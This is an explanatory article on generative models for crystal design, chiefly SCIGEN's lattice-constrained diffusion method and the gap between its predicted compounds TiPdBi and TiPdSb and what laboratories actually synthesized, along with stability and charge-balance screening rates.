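Stricter tests reveal more failures that a rule could prevent. In John and colleagues' comparison, 81 percent of MatterGen's formulas passed, compared with 92 percent of real test crystals, so exceptions in real chemistry explain only part of the failures. A larger training set may not prevent the rest. In a random sample of Alexandria, one of the two sources of MatterGen's larger dataset, 93.4 percent of crystals passed the lenient test, fewer than among experimentally known crystals. MatterGen trained only on the more stable part of that database, but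 a model can still learn unusual chemistry from calculated compounds that nobody has made.

*Crys-JEPA* reports that 40.1 percent of the crystals from the larger version of MatterGen were stable, unique and novel according to DFT, but only 35.1 percent also passed a validity check, which in this field normally includes charge balance. About one in eight of the stable, unique and novel crystals failed the check. A charge rule would discard real discoveries if these failures resemble caesium superoxide, but it would catch errors that an energy calculation misses if they resemble TbSmF30, the implausible fluoride from GNoME's list.

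## SCIGEN: constraints on geometry and a test in the laboratory

SCIGEN (Structural Constraint Integration in a GENerative model) also adds a rule to a diffusion model, but the rule concerns geometry instead of charge. It forces chosen atoms into a flat pattern, such as a grid of triangles, and the model generates the rest of the crystal around them. The method comes from Mingda Li's group at MIT, and four of its authors also worked on CrysVCD. *Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (Okabe, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and an attempt to make two of the compounds it proposed. *Nature Materials* published the paper online in September 2025 and in its February 2026 issue.

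### Why the pattern matters

In many magnetic materials, each magnetic atom has a spin, which makes it act like a tiny bar magnet, and neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Four atoms in a square can all have spins opposite to their neighbours', but three atoms in a triangle can't, because once two spins are opposite, the third must point the same way as one of them.

Suppose each spin can point only up or down, and each pair of neighbours contributes −J to the energy if the spins are opposite and +J if they are the same. The square has four pairs and reaches −4J, in just two arrangements. The triangle has three pairs, and its lowest energy is

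−J − J + J = −J

Six of the triangle's eight possible arrangements have this energy. Physicists call this conflict frustration. A lattice of triangles can have so many equally good arrangements that the spins never settle into a fixed order, even near absolute zero. One possible result is a quantum spin liquid, in which the spins keep fluctuating together. Such a material could help build quantum computers that resist errors. A decade of research has produced only about a dozen candidates, and MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* (2025) notes that none has been confirmed.

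Other patterns affect how electrons move. The kagome lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, with hexagons in the gaps. The Lieb lattice is a square grid with an extra atom in the middle of each edge. In both lattices, electron waves can cancel out along the paths that would carry an electron away. The electron's energy then barely depends on its momentum. Physicists call this a flat band. Electrons in a flat band hardly move, so the forces between them matter more, which may lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity.

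A generator told to produce a certain overall symmetry won't necessarily produce such a pattern. If identical hexagonal layers are stacked with a sideways shift, the crystal as a whole loses its hexagonal symmetry, although each layer keeps its pattern. The pattern doesn't guarantee the desired property either. Robert Cava, a Princeton chemist who worked on SCIGEN, told MIT that for quantum spin liquids the right lattice is "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

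### Reimposing the pattern at every step

To start a run, the user chooses the pattern, the element that forms it, the distance d between neighbours and the total number of atoms in the cell. Okabe and colleagues used ten magnetic elements, including iron, cobalt and gadolinium, and took realistic distances from MP-20. The pattern determines the base of the cell.

| Pattern | Pattern atoms per cell | Neighbours of each atom | Edge of the cell's base |
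|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1 | 6 | d |
| Honeycomb | 2 | 3 | √3 × d |
| Kagome | 3 | 4 | 2 × d |

For a kagome lattice of iron with d = 2.5 Å, the base has edges of 5 Å, and the iron atoms sit at (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). In a ten-atom cell, the model generates the elements and positions of the other seven atoms. It also generates the third edge of the cell, which sets the spacing between layers.

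Generation takes 1,000 steps, as in ordinary diffusion. At each step, the program combines two versions of the crystal:

M = m × C + (1 − m) × U

C is the desired pattern with the amount of random noise set for that step, and U is the crystal the network has just denoised. The mask m is 1 for every quantity the pattern fixes and 0 for everything else. The network uses the combined crystal M in the next step.

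Suppose one coordinate of an iron atom should end at 0.5. Partway through the run, the network moves it from 0.58 to 0.60. The program replaces this value with a new noisy copy of the target, such as 0.46. If the network moves a free atom from 0.20 to 0.22, the program keeps the change. The noise shrinks as the run continues, so the iron atom ends at exactly 0.5, and the network has had many steps to adjust the free atoms to it. The program adds noise to the target because the network was trained on crystals in which every part was equally noisy.

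Image generators use a similar technique, called inpainting, to fill in the missing part of a picture. SCIGEN requires no retraining, so in principle it works with any diffusion model. Okabe and colleagues used a version of DiffCSP that also generates the atom types. For Lieb-like oxides, they also tested a variant of SCIGEN that stops enforcing the pattern after the early steps, so that the atoms can settle into more natural bond lengths.

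The researchers give a proof that SCIGEN effectively samples from the original model's distribution, restricted to crystals with the pattern, and conclude that it preserves the stability of the generated materials. But restricting a distribution can change the share of crystals that are stable. If a model generates 1,000 crystals and 500 are stable, but only 2 of its 10 kagome crystals are, then 20 percent of the crystals from a perfect kagome sampler would be stable, instead of 50 percent. Ryotaro Okabe, the first author, acknowledged to MIT that with this approach "the ratio of stable materials goes down".

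### From ten million structures to 26,000

Okabe and colleagues used SCIGEN to generate 10.06 million structures and passed them through four quick filters. The first was SMACT's charge-balance test. The second removed crystals with too many atoms for their volume. The third was a neural network that predicted whether the energy above hull was below 0.1 eV per atom, and was right for 83 percent of its test cases. The fourth was another network, trained on MP-20 crystals with added noise to recognize distorted structures.

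| Stage | Structures | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10.06 million | – |
| Passed the four filters | 1.01 million | 10% |
| Chosen for DFT | 26,000 | 2.6% |
| Completed the DFT calculation | 24,743 | 95% |
| Reached an energy minimum within 150 steps | about 13,000 | 53% |

The researchers tested only a sample of 26,000 structures because computing time was limited. If the sample is representative, about 5 percent of the generated structures would pass both the filters and the DFT relaxation (10 percent × 53 percent).

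That last test is much weaker than CrysVCD's phonon test, so the 53 percent is not comparable with CrysVCD's 68 percent. It shows that the atoms settled, but the program kept each crystal's symmetry fixed while they moved, so the test can miss distortions that break the symmetry. The calculations also ignored spin, although all the structures were built around magnetic elements. Neither the energy above hull nor phonon stability was checked with DFT.

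To find magnetic materials, the researchers used another neural network, which had an accuracy of 92 percent and classified 41 percent of the relaxed structures as magnetically ordered. The choice of elements explains much of this result. The network classified 98.5 percent of the structures with iron and all of those with gadolinium as magnetic, but only 19.1 percent of those with neodymium. The effect of the geometry is unknown because there is no comparison set with the same elements in other patterns. The spins in a quantum spin liquid stay disordered, so the 41 percent is not a count of spin-liquid candidates.

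### Four antiferromagnets from 110,000 structures

A second generator for magnetic materials, SG-CDVAE, had even larger losses. Osama (2026) describes it in *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics*. It uses the symmetry of the whole crystal. One part of the network encodes the atoms and their positions, and another encodes the symmetry. To generate a crystal, the model first predicts a compatible symmetry and then builds the structure.

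The developers were looking for antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions and cancel out. These materials resist magnetic interference and could be useful in fast memory. The developers generated about 110,000 structures and screened them down to 80 highly symmetrical antiferromagnets. According to further calculations, four were thermodynamically and dynamically stable.

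That is one success in 27,500 structures. Many structures were rejected for reasons unrelated to stability, because even a stable crystal would be dropped if it was not an antiferromagnet. The last step is more informative about stability. Only 5 percent of the candidates with the desired magnetism and symmetry passed the stability tests. The four successes were validated only by computation.

### The two compounds

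Okabe, Cheng and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of the SCIGEN work as *Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates*. It contained no experiments and described synthesis as a crucial next step. For the journal article, the researchers chose two predicted compounds that nobody had reported before, TiPdBi and TiPdSb, which combine titanium and palladium with bismuth or antimony. The laboratories of Weiwei Xie, who also worked on CrysVCD, and Robert Cava melted the elements together in an electric arc, but the crystals they obtained had different compositions from those predicted.

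| Compound | Titanium | Palladium | Bismuth or antimony | Measured magnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiPdBi (predicted) | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| TiPd0.22Bi0.88 (made) | 48% | 10% | 42% | Paramagnetic |
| TiPdSb (predicted) | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| Ti0.5Pd1.5Sb (made) | 17% | 50% | 33% | Diamagnetic |

The percentages are shares of the atoms. The first compound has less than a quarter of the predicted palladium per titanium atom. The second compound's percentages are consistent with a crystal in which palladium occupies half of the titanium sites. Both compounds also have a different symmetry from the one predicted.

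A paramagnetic material is weakly attracted to a magnet because its spins, which are disordered on their own, line up slightly with the field. A diamagnetic material is weakly repelled. Both behaviours are common (aluminium is paramagnetic and copper diamagnetic), so the measurements are not evidence of an exotic quantum state, although MIT describes the compounds as having "exotic magnetic traits".

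The article's main text doesn't predict either compound's magnetism, so the measurements can't be compared with a prediction there. It also doesn't name the lattice of the predicted crystals. Titanium, palladium, bismuth and antimony are not among the ten elements that formed the patterns in the large run, so the two compounds seem to have come from a separate run, and their synthesis is weak evidence about the ten million structures.

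Accounts of the result differ in how much they claim, and the cautious version fits the compositions best. In the article's section on the experiments, Okabe and colleagues attribute the differences to disorder and competing phases and write that the experiments do not serve as "direct validations". In the introduction, however, they describe the results as closely aligned with the calculations, and MIT repeats this in similar words in its announcement. In the accepted manuscript, they called the compounds "inspired by SCIGEN's prediction", a phrase missing from the published abstract. By 2026, Martirossyan, Pan and colleagues were citing SCIGEN for the "successful synthesis of two predicted materials" in *Framework-Constrained Materials Generation*.

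### Why a stable crystal may not form

Competing phases are one obstacle, especially because known hulls are often incomplete. Another is the order in which crystals form as a melt cools. If a palladium-rich compound solidifies first, the remaining liquid has too little palladium for the intended compound.

In *Superconductors in the PtPb3Bi Structure Type*, Verbitsky, Merino and colleagues give an example of how a small change can favour another phase. They made relatives of PtPb3Bi, a compound of platinum, lead and bismuth, by replacing the platinum with gold, palladium or rhodium. When they tried nickel, whose atoms are considerably smaller, the elements formed a different structure. The ratio of lead to bismuth shifted even in the gold, palladium and rhodium compounds.

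The reaction route can also prevent a stable compound from forming. Suppose a mixture of elements would release 0.40 eV per atom by turning into the desired compound. If an intermediate forms first and releases 0.38 eV, only 0.02 eV per atom is left to drive the last step, and the reaction may stop there. Heat speeds up such steps enormously. For a process with an energy barrier E, the rate is roughly proportional to

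exp(−E / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a barrier of 2 eV, the process runs nearly 10²⁶ times as fast at 1,300 kelvin as at room temperature. But the same heat can let a metastable crystal decompose, so chemists may have to find a temperature that is high enough for one reaction and too low for the other.

High temperatures also favour disorder, an effect that standard hull calculations leave out. When two elements mix randomly in equal amounts over a set of sites, the free energy falls by kT × ln 2 per site, or 0.09 eV at 1,500 kelvin. In a compound like TiPdSb, where titanium and palladium occupy two thirds of the sites, this would be 0.06 eV per atom. The disordered crystal would be favoured at that temperature if ordering the two metals lowered the energy by less than this. As the crystal cools, the atoms may move too slowly to rearrange into the ordered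 structure.

Disorder can also change a crystal's symmetry. Martirossyan and colleagues compare caesium chloride with a simple metal such as iron. Both have atoms at the corners and centre of a cube, but the two positions are equivalent in the metal, which gives it an additional symmetry. Mixing two elements randomly over both positions has the same effect. This may partly explain why the symmetry of SCIGEN's two compounds differed from the prediction.

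Some developers try to account for these obstacles during design. According to *Inverse Design of Inorganic Compounds with Generative AI* (2026), a generator called WyCryst can target a measure of synthesizability alongside band gap and formation energy. Such a measure can guide a search, but it doesn't specify how to make the material.

### Success rates and disputes over novelty

Few studies report how many predicted crystals chemists tried to make, and the known success rates are low. Di Gianluca and colleagues made 8 of the 34 compounds they tried from public databases, and 3 of those were already known. MatterGen's developers made one of four, and whether it is new is disputed. Neither of SCIGEN's two compounds had the predicted composition. The samples are too small and the selection methods too different to calculate an overall rate, but all three success rates are far below the shares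 of crystals that pass computed stability tests. CrysVCD has no such rate because neither the preprint nor MIT's announcement reports a synthesized material.

The success rate also depends on what counts as new. Martirossyan and colleagues point out that most predicted crystals that count as stable, unique and novel are new formulas in known structure types, of which one large catalogue lists only 2,050. They leave open whether generators are poor at inventing structures or most workable structures already occur in nature. They take the second possibility seriously in their own model, which keeps the atomic positions of a known crystal and generates only the elements and the volume.

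SCIGEN has the opposite risk because it imposes patterns that are rare or absent in known materials. Okabe and colleagues show no example for one of these patterns, the great rhombitrihexagonal lattice, because stable crystals were hard to generate. The difficulty could come from a limit of DiffCSP, or the pattern may not suit real atoms.

Predicting a new property of a material that chemists can already make avoids much of the problem. Verbitsky and colleagues began their work after an AI method correctly predicted that PtPb3Bi is a superconductor. They then also found superconductivity in the gold, palladium and rhodium compounds.

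### One good material or many stable ones

Li defended SCIGEN's lower share of stable materials when MIT announced the method in September 2025. Li told MIT that large companies' models generate materials optimized for stability, but that materials science doesn't usually advance that way. Li saw no need for ten million new materials because "we just need one really good material". Two months earlier, Li's group had posted the CrysVCD preprint, which mainly reports higher stability rates.

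The two aims are compatible. If researchers can test n crystals, the number of useful materials they can expect to find is

n × s × u

where s is the share that is stable and u is the share of stable crystals that are useful. CrysVCD's fine-tuning raises s, and SCIGEN is meant to raise u. Suppose a general generator has s = 50 percent and u = 1 in 100,000, while one restricted to a promising lattice has s = 5 percent and u = 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 tests, the first would find 0.05 useful materials on average and the second 0.5. The restricted search is ten times as productive, although its stable share is ten times lower.

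If Cava is right that a quantum spin liquid needs one of these lattices, a search for spin liquids loses nothing by leaving out all other crystals. But Okabe and colleagues did not measure u, and SCIGEN has not yet led to a useful material. Stability also still matters under Li's argument, because the one good material has to last long enough for someone to use it.

A higher share of stable crystals does not always produce more different candidates. Shang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic crystal generation with site-resolved magnetic moments via Gaussian-mixture retargeting*, warn that a generator with a higher pass rate may repeat the same formulas more often. They modelled this effect and tested it in two runs of ten million draws. For example, if 8,000 of 10,000 crystals pass but are spread evenly over only 1,000 possible formulas, the search finds at most 1,000 different formulas.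 If only 4,000 pass but are spread evenly over 5,000 formulas, it finds about 2,750. Fine-tuning for stability helps only if the generator keeps enough variety, which the CrysVCD preprint does not measure.

Combining the two methods seems feasible because both use DiffCSP. CrysVCD could generate a charge-balanced formula with enough magnetic atoms for the lattice (at least three for kagome), and SCIGEN could hold those atoms in place while DiffCSP arranges the others. This would move the charge test from the end of SCIGEN's run to the beginning. CrysVCD would first need to cover more elements, because it excludes the lanthanides, which make up five of SCIGEN's ten magnetic elements.
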